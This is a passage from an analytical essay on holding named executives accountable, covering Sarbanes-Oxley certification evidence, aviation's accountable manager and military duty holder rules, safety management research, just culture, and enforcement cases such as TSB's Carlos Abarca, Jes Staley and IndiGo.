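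The studies differ in how well they deal with these problems:

| Study | What it compares | What the result could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Large companies' share prices around certification and at other times | Mainly certification, but only its value as news |
| Hirtle | Banks under the order and banks outside it that were, on average, much smaller | Certification, or other news that affected larger banks more |
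| Griffin and Lont | The same companies in 2002 and in earlier years | Certification, WorldCom and the passage of the Act |
| *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* | Accruals before, during and after the order | Certification and the scandals |
| Mastrolia | Quarterly results before and after certification | Certification, the rest of the Act and the scandals |
| Cohen and colleagues | Accounts from 1987 to 2001 and from 2002 to 2005 | The whole Act, the scandals and changes in pay |

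The studies that come closest to isolating certification measure its effect on share prices over a few days. Studies of the quality of accounts over several years mostly capture the effect of the whole Act. More recent studies add years of data but still can't separate certification from the Act's other provisions, because every public company has had to certify since August 2002 and there is no similar group without certification to compare them with.

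Researchers could use the SEC's $1.2 billion cutoff for a limited test of certification, by comparing companies just above it with those just below, which were probably very similar otherwise. The two groups faced different rules for only two months, long enough for most companies to file just one quarterly report. The smaller companies also knew by late July that they would soon have to certify, so some may already have been checking their accounts more carefully.

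There is more evidence on the Act as a whole, but it is not much more decisive. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers. Surveys of well-informed people suggested that the Act had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, but they declined over time. The D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), notes that many of the harms critics predicted never happened, but that it is hard to show that the Act did more good than harm.

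The SEC's proposal to raise the threshold for the auditor's check of controls to $2 billion in publicly traded shares could provide a better test. Researchers could compare the accounts of newly exempt companies, whose officers would still have to certify, with those of companies just above the threshold. If the exempt companies' accounts got worse, certification would evidently not be enough on its own. If nothing changed, certification might be more effective than the studies from 2002 suggest, or neither safeguard might make much difference.

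## The accountable manager in aviation

Aviation rules make one person at each airline responsible for its budget and accountable to the regulator for how the airline runs. By contrast, a Sarbanes-Oxley certification covers whether a company's reports are accurate, so an executive can cut the maintenance budget and still sign honestly.

### One manager and the people underneath

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements* require an operator to appoint an accountable manager with authority to ensure that all its activities "can be financed and carried out" to the required standard. The manager is also responsible for establishing and maintaining an effective management system. The European Union wrote the rule, the UK kept it after leaving, and the CAA enforces it in Britain.

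This includes what most countries call a safety management system, a documented process for finding hazards, assessing risks, acting on them and checking the result. Suppose several pilots report that fuel trucks at one airport park too close to taxiing aircraft. The airline records the hazard, judges how likely a collision is and how bad it would be, gets the airport to move the trucks, and checks a month later whether the reports have stopped. The CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* also requires the operator to define clear lines of accountability, including the accountable manager's own "direct safety accountability".

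Several people and a committee support the accountable manager:

- Nominated persons run the main parts of the operation, such as flying, crew training and maintenance. They have to keep the operator in compliance and are ultimately responsible to the accountable manager.
- The compliance monitoring manager organises audits and reports what they find. This person has direct access to the accountable manager and may not be one of the nominated persons, because nobody should audit their own department.
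- The safety manager looks after the safety management system, helps staff identify hazards, follows up internal investigations and advises on safety.
- The safety review board brings together the heads of department, with the accountable manager in the chair. According to the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, it should check that the airline acts on safety problems in good time, and ensure that it allocates enough resources to meet its safety goals.

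The safety manager can take information straight to the accountable manager. This matters when, for example, the head of flight operations would rather not pass on a report about tired pilots.

The accountable manager also signs a statement that the operator will continuously follow the rules and its own procedures. *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says the operator's documents should include this statement, the names of the accountable manager and the nominated persons, and a chart of who reports to whom. The chart serves the same purpose as a bank's responsibilities map but is much simpler, because every line on it ends at the same person. A gap like the one at the fictional Tarn Bank, where nobody's statement covered the system that failed, would still cause trouble inside an airline, but the accountable manager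 would remain in charge.

The law requires an accountable manager but not a safety manager. EASA explains that the safety manager appears only in its "acceptable means of compliance", a standard way of meeting the law that operators may replace with another if the regulator agrees. Small operators can combine roles. If an operator has up to 20 full-time staff and fairly simple operations, an accountable manager who is competent to monitor compliance may do that job too. Combining the two roles is sensible for a firm with two aircraft, but it removes most of the independent checking.

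### The international and American versions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member countries are expected to write into their own laws. Annex 19, its standards on safety management, calls the accountable manager the "accountable executive". *Considering the Accountable Manager's Aviation Safety Management System (SMS) Responsibilities*, an article by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services, describes this person as ultimately responsible, on the organisation's behalf, for implementing and maintaining the safety management system.

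The American rule is more explicit about power. Under Part 5 of the US aviation regulations, set out in the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the company must identify an accountable executive who meets four conditions. This person:

1. has final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows;
2. controls the money those operations need;
3. controls the staff they need;
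4. retains ultimate responsibility for their safety performance.

The European rule mentions only the authority to finance and carry out the work, though that authority probably requires some control over staffing. The fourth condition is a larger difference, because it also makes the American manager responsible for how safe the operation turns out to be, while a European accountable manager's main duties concern compliance and the management system. The American wording is therefore stricter when an airline follows every rule but still has a poor safety record.

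The accountable executive must sign the company's safety policy, which under the FAA's *Title 14* must include a clear statement about providing the necessary resources. The executive must also review safety performance regularly, order action when it is poor, and approve any emergency plan the company needs. The executive designates managers to do the daily work and report back.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, applied Part 5 only to airlines when it introduced the rule in 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and in December 2020 Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement to manufacturers. The FAA's 2024 rule covers companies that hold approval for both the design and the production of an aircraft, engine or propeller, as well as some that license their designs to others or build under licence. The FAA estimated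 that there were about 65 such companies. They had to submit a plan by November 28, 2024, and must have the whole system working by May 28, 2027.

The rule also covers roughly 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air tour companies. They must comply and submit a declaration of compliance by the same 2027 deadline, which is a year later than the FAA first proposed. With less than a year left, most had not submitted one, according to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026). Many may be waiting for the deadline. The FAA does not expect small operators to buy elaborate software and suggests that notebooks and whiteboards may be enough.

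### Why the role follows the money

The aviation rule makes the person who can approve or refuse safety measures responsible for that decision. Most safety measures cost money or reduce flying, and a safety manager can only ask for them. If the law made the safety manager responsible instead, a chief executive who had refused a request could say after an accident that safety was somebody else's job.

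The rule also makes it harder for the accountable manager to plead ignorance, because the people who know about problems have direct access to the person who can pay to fix them. To avoid bad news, an accountable manager would have to stay away from the compliance monitoring manager and skip meetings of the board they are supposed to chair.

The rule gives more weight to the accountable manager's authority over money than to their technical knowledge. The CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements*, which apply to organisations that manage the upkeep of aircraft, require the accountable manager to show only a "basic understanding" of the regulation, while the nominated persons must show relevant knowledge and experience. This seems sensible, because a chief executive can hire an engineer for technical advice, but an engineer who finds a corroded wing still needs someone with authority over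 money to approve the repair.

A job title doesn't prove that someone has this authority. Suppose a large group owns a small airline and approves all of the airline's spending above £50,000. The airline's chief executive may look like the obvious accountable manager, but cannot ensure funding for anything above that limit. The group would have to delegate more authority to the chief executive or name someone who already has it. An EASA working group surveyed operators about this and found that ultimate accountability for safety mostly did rest with the accountable manager, who in some cases was the chief executive, but only nine operators replied.

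An airline that is nearly bankrupt still has to meet the standard for every flight it operates, so if it cannot afford to maintain 20 aircraft, it must fly fewer. The accountable manager therefore always has a lawful option, though taking it may ruin the airline.

### An invented case: two missing planners

Suppose a fictional airline, Corran Air, flies 20 turboprops. Its maintenance chief, the nominated person for keeping the aircraft airworthy, runs a team of 16 that schedules inspections and repairs, checks that they happen and keeps the records. Each aircraft needs about 30 hours of the team's work a week, so the fleet needs 600 hours. Sixteen people working 35 hours each provide 560 hours even if nobody is ill, which is enough to look after only 18 aircraft properly.

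The maintenance chief asks for two more planners, at £70,000 a year each. Corran's parent company has just frozen hiring. The accountable manager, who is also Corran's chief executive, can do one of three things:

- Fund the posts. This costs £140,000 a year, and because new planners need three months' training, Corran also has to pay for contractors until they are ready.
- Cut the flying. Parking two aircraft brings the work down to 540 hours a week, but loses perhaps £200,000 of profit a month.
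- Carry on with 20 aircraft and 16 people. Sooner or later the team will miss an inspection, and Corran is already breaking the rules, which require enough qualified staff for the work it does.

Hiring is the cheapest lawful choice, but the freeze makes the case difficult. The accountable manager should overrule the freeze if they can. If they can't, they lack the authority the role requires, and should park the two aircraft and tell the parent company that it has to delegate more power or appoint somebody else.

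Now suppose the accountable manager carries on as before. In February an inspector finds that two aircraft have flown past the due date for a landing-gear check. The maintenance chief's request is on file, the safety review board discussed it in November at a meeting the accountable manager chaired, and the manual contains the accountable manager's signed commitment to follow the rules. The accountable manager would find it hard to claim ignorance, and the hiring freeze is no excuse. The maintenance chief could also be faulted, because a nominated person is responsible for compliance, which means keeping overdue aircraft on the ground as well as asking for help.

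The accountable manager has a better defence if the maintenance chief never asked. But the rules still require Corran to audit itself and to have a system for planning enough staff. If Corran had no such system, the accountable manager is at fault for not creating one. If it had one and the maintenance chief entered false figures, the accountable manager is in much the same position as the officers of the fictional Larkin Industrial, whose sales manager lied on a form.

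The accountable manager can still refuse some of the maintenance chief's requests. If the chief next asks for £2 million of software that predicts when parts will fail, the rules do not require it. The accountable manager may therefore treat the request as an ordinary business decision, unless Corran's own risk assessments show that its present methods are inadequate.

### The certificate as leverage

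An airline cannot sell tickets without an air operator certificate, which gives the regulator power over who becomes accountable manager. The regulator checks the airline's nominees before issuing the certificate. After that, the CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* requires the CAA's approval before any change to the airline's lines of accountability, including replacing the accountable manager. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, the airline should apply at least 30 days before a change to its certificate and give at least 20 days' notice of a new nominated person or safety manager. If someone leaves unexpectedly, the airline should tell the CAA as soon as possible.

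European rules treat the lack of an accountable manager as one of the most serious failings an operator can have, in the same class as falsifying documents to get a certificate. The authority must immediately limit or stop the operator's activities until the operator corrects the problem.

This leverage differs from that of UK financial regulators over a senior manager. To punish a banker under the duty of responsibility, a regulator has to prove that the bank broke a rule and that the banker did not take reasonable steps. An aviation authority that has lost confidence in how an airline is run can restrict the airline's certificate without proving that any individual was at fault, which gives the owners an urgent reason to replace the accountable manager themselves. But the personnel rule sets no fine or ban for the accountable manager, so one who leaves before the problems come to light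 may lose nothing, although prosecutors in some countries have charged airline executives after crashes.

Suspending a large airline's certificate strands thousands of passengers and may bankrupt the company, so a regulator will be reluctant to do it unless there is real danger. Restrictions on particular routes or aircraft are easier to impose, so they are probably more credible threats.

American rules give the FAA less say over who holds the role. Part 5 only requires the company to identify the accountable executive. The FAA approves manufacturers' implementation plans. Charter operators submit a declaration instead, and the FAA can ask to see the evidence behind it.

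### Military duty holders

British military aviation has a version of this role in which named people are responsible for the danger itself. On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. According to the published summary of his *Nimrod Review*, the loss had nothing to do with the flight crew. The review's subtitle was "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities".

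The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including an independent military regulator and "an entirely new Duty Holder structure". The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010. Within six weeks it had sent duty holders its first guidance on their legal accountability, according to FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety*.

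The chain of duty holders runs from the heads of the armed services through senior commanders to the officers in charge of individual air stations or forces. The authority's current rule, *RA 1020*, makes each of them responsible for ensuring that the risk to life from flying in their area is both "as low as reasonably practicable" and tolerable. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would take effort or money out of all proportion to the benefit. A risk that meets this test may still be intolerable. For example, if an old aircraft has a fault that nobody can fix and that is likely to kill a crew within a few years, the duty holder should not let it fly.

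Another rule, *RA 1210*, describes duty holders as having a "personal Duty of Care" to the people their operations affect. It applies equally to civilian contractors that fly military aircraft, where the responsible person is called the Accountable Manager (Military Flying).

Military duty holders usually have less control over money than civil accountable managers. The commander of an air station cannot buy a new fleet or order a manufacturer to redesign a fuel pipe, but can restrict or stop flying and can refer a risk to a more senior duty holder with more options. The military scheme therefore relies on the power to stop work rather than the power to fund it, as the civil rule does. Stopping is harder in wartime, when grounding an aircraft may endanger soldiers elsewhere, which is a good reason for a senior person to make the decision and accept the risk in their own name.

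There is little public evidence on whether duty holders have made military flying safer. An outside panel audited the new regulator in 2012 and 2014, as Haddon-Cave had recommended. The panel's *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* covers how well the authority had implemented the review. Such audits can more easily confirm that the structure exists than show that it prevents accidents.

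### Whether any of this prevents accidents

There is more research on safety management systems than on the people accountable for them, though most of it is weak. Thomas (2012) wrote *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents. A search of seven databases found 2,009 articles, but only 37 measured whether such a system, or part of one, affected safety. Three of the 37 were about aviation.

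Nearly half of the 37 studies relied only on what people reported about safety in their own organisation. If a manager who likes the new system fills in a questionnaire about both the system and the safety record, the two will tend to look related even if they are not. The only randomised trial did not measure safety outcomes.

The results were best for everyday workplace injuries, such as falls and crushed fingers. Most of the studies with objective figures on these injuries found that at least some part of a safety management system helped, and two found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified system. Only four studies had objective figures for industries where the main concern is a rare disaster. One of them found that a standard audit of safety management did not predict leaks of dangerous material. Another found no real relationship between everyday safety and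 rare disasters, so a drop in injuries among an airline's baggage handlers is weak evidence that its risk of a crash has fallen.

One of the four is more encouraging for the idea of a responsible executive. In the UK's offshore oil and gas industry, management commitment was associated with lower accident rates. But commitment is not the same as legal accountability, and managers may find it easier to seem committed at a site that is already safe.

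The report's contents do not justify the strength of its official summary, which concludes that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. The discussion inside concludes that even the most recent research could not adequately answer whether they do. Thomas fairly points out in the systems' favour that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that some parts of a safety management system, such as investigating accidents to avoid repeating them, are close to common sense. This argument is weaker for the system as a whole, because a long list of sensible activities can spread staff too thinly.

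The position has not changed much since. When critics of the American extension asked for evidence, the FAA acknowledged a lack of studies documenting lower accident rates. It relied instead on accident reports, and identified 50 accidents from 2015 to 2019 in which a safety management system at the manufacturer or operator could have reduced the risk, though it called the probability of this uncertain. It estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year, excluding what companies spend on fixing the hazards they find. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* also reports that many experts believe in these systems, but that a shortage of suitable statistics makes the benefit hard to demonstrate.

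A company can also have a safety management system and not use it. In 2020 a helicopter crashed in Calabasas, California, killing nine people. The operator had such a system, but investigators found that a lack of use and oversight of it contributed to the accident, according to the FAA. In Australia, several recent investigations found significant problems with how operators ran their systems, which led the ATSB to begin its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*.

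#### Why accident rates can't settle it

Flying has become much safer over the period in which these rules spread. Halldale's *What the IATA Safety Report Means for Aviation Training* puts the global accident rate at 3.72 per million flights in 2005 and about 1.13 in 2024. It credits a combination of technology, regulatory oversight, safety management systems and training. Transport Canada's *Background* attributes the steady improvement of earlier decades to better technology. Accountable managers could have contributed to the later fall, but so could better cockpit warnings, and the overall rate does not show how much each contributed.

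Accidents are also too rare for a good comparison. At the 2024 rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect an accident about once every nine years. If a strong accountable manager cut the risk by a quarter, the airline would expect one about every twelve years, a difference that nobody could detect during one person's time in the job. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need nearly 200 million flights at airlines with strong accountable managers and as many at airlines without them. Together, that is almost ten years of all the airline flights in the world. Every airline under these rules must have an accountable manager, so there is no obvious group without one.

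#### Studies of the managers themselves

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Study* (2017) reports a survey of European airlines in which 35 chief executives and accountable managers, and 15 safety managers, rated their companies' safety management. The chief executives and accountable managers had an average confidence of 79%, compared with 61% for the safety managers.

The sample is tiny, and safety managers might be too gloomy because their job is to look for problems. But the consultants who ran the survey had often seen management teams with production targets give their leaders an inflated picture of safety. They also thought that safety managers often understood the risks better but struggled to explain them convincingly. If so, direct access to the accountable manager is not enough, because a head of operations may still present a more persuasive case.

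Researchers have also studied senior managers in air traffic control. *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment* (Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues, 2014) used interviews with 60 of them to learn which skills and knowledge lie behind visible commitment to safety. *Safety Intelligence* asked 76 people who reported directly to chief executives to describe an ideal chief executive. These studies may help an airline choose an accountable manager, but they do not measure whether making that person legally accountable makes flying safer, and no published study appears to.

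### Just culture

An accountable manager can fix only the problems that people report, and people do not report their own mistakes if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Aviation addresses this with a policy called just culture. A 2014 European Union regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff or others for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under this policy, a mechanic who realises on the way home that a spanner may still be inside an engine should be able to phone the airline without fear of punishment, but a mechanic who signed for an inspection without doing it is not protected.

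American rules require companies to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards and mistakes "without concern of reprisal", though the smallest one-pilot operators are exempt. The FAA also requires the safety policy to define unacceptable behaviour and when it will lead to discipline.

It is hard to agree on where honest error ends. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* used interviews and surveys at airlines in the European Union, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific. Pilots and managers differed on culpability, on the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and on what would happen if airlines introduced more consequences. The pilots' view matters more for reporting, because a pilot who expects to be blamed will keep quiet even if the managers would have been lenient.

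Protecting a mechanic who makes a mistake is usually consistent with punishing an executive for what happens as a result, because they have done different things. The mechanic made an error and reported it. An accountable manager who reads 30 reports about exhausted mechanics and refuses to hire more has made a decision, with time to think and good information. Protecting the people who write the reports also helps hold the executive accountable, because the reports create a record of what the executive knew.

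There are two real conflicts, however, and one concerns executives who make honest mistakes themselves. Suppose an accountable manager has money for either new de-icing equipment or more simulator training. The manager takes good advice and chooses the training, and an iced-up aircraft crashes that winter. The European definition protects "other persons" as well as front-line staff, so there is no good reason to exclude this executive from that protection. Punishing the choice because it turned out badly would teach other executives to write down as little as possible about the options they reject, which is the information a safety investigator most needs.

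The other conflict is that reports can become evidence against the accountable executive. An executive who might be fined or prosecuted over an ignored warning has a reason to want fewer warnings. Confidentiality does not remove this incentive, because it hides who wrote a report but not what it says. Letting someone outside the company see whether reports are coming in helps. Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers that hold both design and production approvals must send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months. Industry groups objected that this could cost nearly $100,000 a year and add nothing, and the FAA replied that companies would already be analysing the reports anyway. Neither side mentioned that the summaries could also point to under-reporting. If a manufacturer with 10,000 employees summarises only three reports, the FAA has good reason to ask its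 accountable executive why there are so few.

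## Which executives have been punished, and for what

In all three regimes, regulators have rarely punished the named executive. When they have, it has usually been for something the executive personally said or did, such as misleading a regulator, and seldom for failing to notice what more junior staff were doing.

### The UK count

The FCA has released most of its figures on senior managers piecemeal, in replies to freedom of information requests. By September 2020 it had opened 34 investigations that involved a senior manager. It pointed out that the regime had covered only 811 banks, building societies and credit unions at first, and that about 48,000 smaller firms had joined less than a year earlier. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* gives a later total of 68 investigations since 2017. The FCA had closed 35 of them and issued two final notices, the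 documents that impose a penalty. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened seven more between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives. That makes about 75 investigations in a little over nine years.

Few of the FCA's senior manager cases end in formal action. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024), the FCA closed 32 of them between 2022 and 2024. In two, it had dropped the suspected breaches of the regime before closing the case. Of the other 30, the FCA reports that two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 in no formal action.

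Of the 23 cases still open in 2024, seven concerned a manager's honesty, integrity or reputation, and three concerned misleading statements. The FCA classed only three as "senior manager failings" and another three as problems with systems and controls, the two categories closest to the regime's original purpose.

Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* reports about one open investigation for every 5,000 senior manager roles. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality?* cites 2022 figures as reason to doubt that the regulator had broken through the "accountability firewall" that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained about.

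Newer figures are less specific. The FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Enforcement data*, but that covers everyone it regulates or investigates, including insider dealers. The same data show that over two years the FCA never used its power to restrict a senior manager's approval without the manager's consent. These figures exclude cases brought by the PRA, one of which is the best example so far of the regime working as Parliament intended.

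### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who had run the Spanish arm of SABIS, was responsible for the project.

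TSB switched over on the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. Customers' data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch banking all failed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

Abarca was clearly in charge, since his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but he was the one responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

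SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts. It considered four of them critical. On April 5, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready, although some tests remained, and that three of the four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were prepared. The fourth confirmed on April 10. That day, TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system.

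On April 17 Abarca signed an attestation for the board, which went into a 972-page memorandum. Only one paragraph dealt with SABIS, repeating the company's assurance that it would be ready and adding that Abarca was satisfied the assurance was reliable. The board never received the letter itself.

The PRA's main objection was that the letter was partly a forecast. SABIS and its suppliers had written about what they expected to finish, and all but one of the confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. In the PRA's view Abarca should have checked several things:

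- whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' confirmations or simply passed them on;
- whether the outstanding work was now complete, by asking for updated confirmations before the board's decision on April 18;
- whether SABIS was capable of running the platform at all. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and they had gone wrong. Abarca had helped write a report on this in October 2017, which found defects that testing had missed and slow recovery from faults, but TSB never formally reassessed SABIS.

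The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure his part of the bank followed the outsourcing rules. That is close to a negligence standard, and it is the one the regime was designed to enforce. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It accepted that he never meant to go ahead with the migration before the bank was ready, and he had been instrumental in postponing it from November 2017.

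The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then cut it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, a little over five weeks' gross pay. The PRA's policy allows it to raise a fine that is too small to deter others, but it decided this one did not need raising. TSB paid £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England.

The case shows that a regulator can punish an honest executive for relying on other people's word. Doing so would have been very difficult if TSB's documents had not put Abarca in charge. The case did not settle whether a senior manager can be liable for subordinates' failings. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* notes that the PRA faulted Abarca for the assurance he himself gave the board. His attestation differed from those the other executives signed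 about their own departments only in its paragraph about SABIS, so a cautious executive might conclude that it is safer to attest to less.

### Jes Staley's two cases

Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021, is the most prominent banker punished under the SMCR. Regulators have fined him in two unrelated cases and banned him only in the second.

The first was about a whistleblower. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired executive whom Staley knew, and Staley's part in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

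The second case was about Staley's friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship, and Staley approved a reply stating that the two men were not close. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), he had described Epstein in e-mails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The reply was also misleading about when they had last been in contact.

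The FCA decided to fine Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior management roles. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal and lost on June 26, 2025. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), the tribunal found that he knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it, and that he had recklessly misled the FCA. It found he had broken the rules on acting with integrity, being open with regulators and telling them what they would reasonably expect to know. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* adds that the tribunal expected him to be especially careful because he had been investigated before.

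The tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had by then refused to give Staley deferred shares he was otherwise due (The Irish Times, *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links*, 2025). Staley did not seek permission to appeal before the deadline.

Neither case had much to do with how Staley ran the bank. Under the old Approved Persons Regime, regulators could also have punished an executive for lying to them, so the ban is weak evidence that the SMCR solved the problem of bankers who plead ignorance.

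### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted reckless bankers to face prison, and Parliament agreed. Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, in force since March 2016, carries a sentence of up to seven years. Prosecutors have to prove that:

1. a senior manager took a decision about the bank's business, agreed to it, or failed to take steps that could have stopped it;
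2. the manager was aware at the time that it might cause the bank to fail;
3. the manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position;
4. the decision did cause the bank to fail.

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with this offence. British banks rarely fail, so there have been few opportunities. The Bank of England's sale of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm to HSBC for £1 in March 2023 counted as a failure under the Act, but the trouble had started at the American parent.

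The offence would be hard to prove even after a larger collapse. The second element again allows managers to defend themselves by showing that they never understood the risk. The fourth, causation, is probably even harder for prosecutors to prove. Banks tend to fail after years of bad lending and then a loss of confidence over a few days, so a defence lawyer can always point to other decisions, other directors and the state of the markets. The offence may still have some value as a warning, but executives who take legal advice will learn that they are unlikely to be convicted.

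### False certificates in the United States

The American certification rule has the same weakness in practice, although the law gives the SEC more means of enforcing it. *Unflexed Muscle*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the legal scholars Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs for false certification from 2020 to 2024. The agency brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone.

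The SEC has never brought a case based only on an officer's negligence in certifying a report, and it has apparently brought one based only on knowing misconduct in certifying. In the rest, it added false certification to a fraud charge that it would have had to prove anyway. It has settled many claims based on negligence, but it adds a fraud charge when an officer refuses to settle. Most of the officers in these cases worked at small companies.

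The Steinbergs see this as a deliberate choice not to use an easy weapon, and they suspect the SEC is reluctant to hold executives of large companies to account for neglect. They may be right, but large companies also have elaborate systems of sub-certification, so their officers can usually show that they asked the right questions. That makes negligence harder to prove against them than the wording of the rule suggests. Small companies have fewer layers, and their chief executives are more likely to have falsified the figures themselves. The number of cases does not show which explanation matters more. To find out where liability begins, the SEC could bring one well-chosen negligence case and let a court decide.

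#### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the jury acquitted him. He had founded and run HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Prosecutors charged him in 2003. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives and employees pleaded guilty, including all five of its former finance chiefs, who blamed Scrushy in court.

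Scrushy argued that his subordinates had run the fraud without his knowledge. On June 28, 2005, after weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts. He later went to prison for bribery in a separate case.

Nobody disputed that Scrushy had signed the certificates, but section 906 also requires prosecutors to prove that the officer knew the report was false. To prove that, they needed witnesses who had made deals with the government, as prosecutors had in the WorldCom trial three months earlier, which involved no such certificates. The WorldCom jury believed those witnesses, but Scrushy's jury didn't believe the ones in his case. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholder lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

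However, a lower-ranking executive, finance chief Weston Smith, did plead guilty to certifying a false report, among other charges, and received 27 months in prison.

The SEC has had more success with section 304, which requires officers to return pay when misconduct forces their company to correct its accounts. In 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the company's fraud. The SEC did not have to prove what he knew. Jenkins settled in 2011 and returned $2.8 million, many times what Abarca paid.

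### Airline executives

#### IndiGo

In December 2025 IndiGo, India's largest airline, ran short of pilots after new limits on their working hours took effect. Over three days it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec* (2026).

India's Directorate General of Civil Aviation fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.45 million. This was reportedly the regulator's largest fine, but Travel Tomorrow (2026) calculates that it was 0.31% of the airline's annual profit. The regulator also demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees to make sure the airline carried out reforms.

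IndiGo's accountable manager was its chief operating officer, Isidre Porqueras, not its chief executive, Pieter Elbers. IndiGo (2026) told investors that the regulator gave Porqueras a warning for failing to assess how the winter schedule and the new limits would affect operations, and gave Elbers a caution for inadequate oversight. Neither had to pay anything. The Free Press Journal's *DGCA slaps ₹22.2 crore fine against IndiGo for December's operational crisis* reports that the regulator threatened in its letters to take harsher action against them personally if it happened again.

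The regulator was harshest on someone below them. It told IndiGo to remove the senior vice-president who ran its operations control centre and not to give him another accountable position, according to Joy in *IndiGo fined Rs 22.2 crore by DGCA for mass flight disruptions*. This fits poorly with the reasoning behind the accountable manager role, which comes with the authority to hire more pilots or sell fewer flights. The head of a control centre has to work with the pilots and schedule that others provide.

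Elbers resigned in March 2026. Varghese's *IndiGo CEO Pieter Elbers resigns with immediate effect* reports that Elbers gave personal reasons. He may have lost the job because of the crisis, but if so, the penalty came from the owners.

India does fine individuals in aviation, though mostly people below the most senior level. In January 2026, an appeal ruling in a separate case about pilots' simulator training upheld fines of 2 million rupees (about $22,000) each on IndiGo's directors of flight operations and training, according to IndiGo's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). In late November, the regulator fined a group of IndiGo staff, some of them in regulated posts, a total of 375,000 rupees after a maintenance audit, according to Akila News' *જાળવણીમાં ખામી બદલ DGCA ની લાલ આંખ* (2026).

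#### Helios and the law of manslaughter

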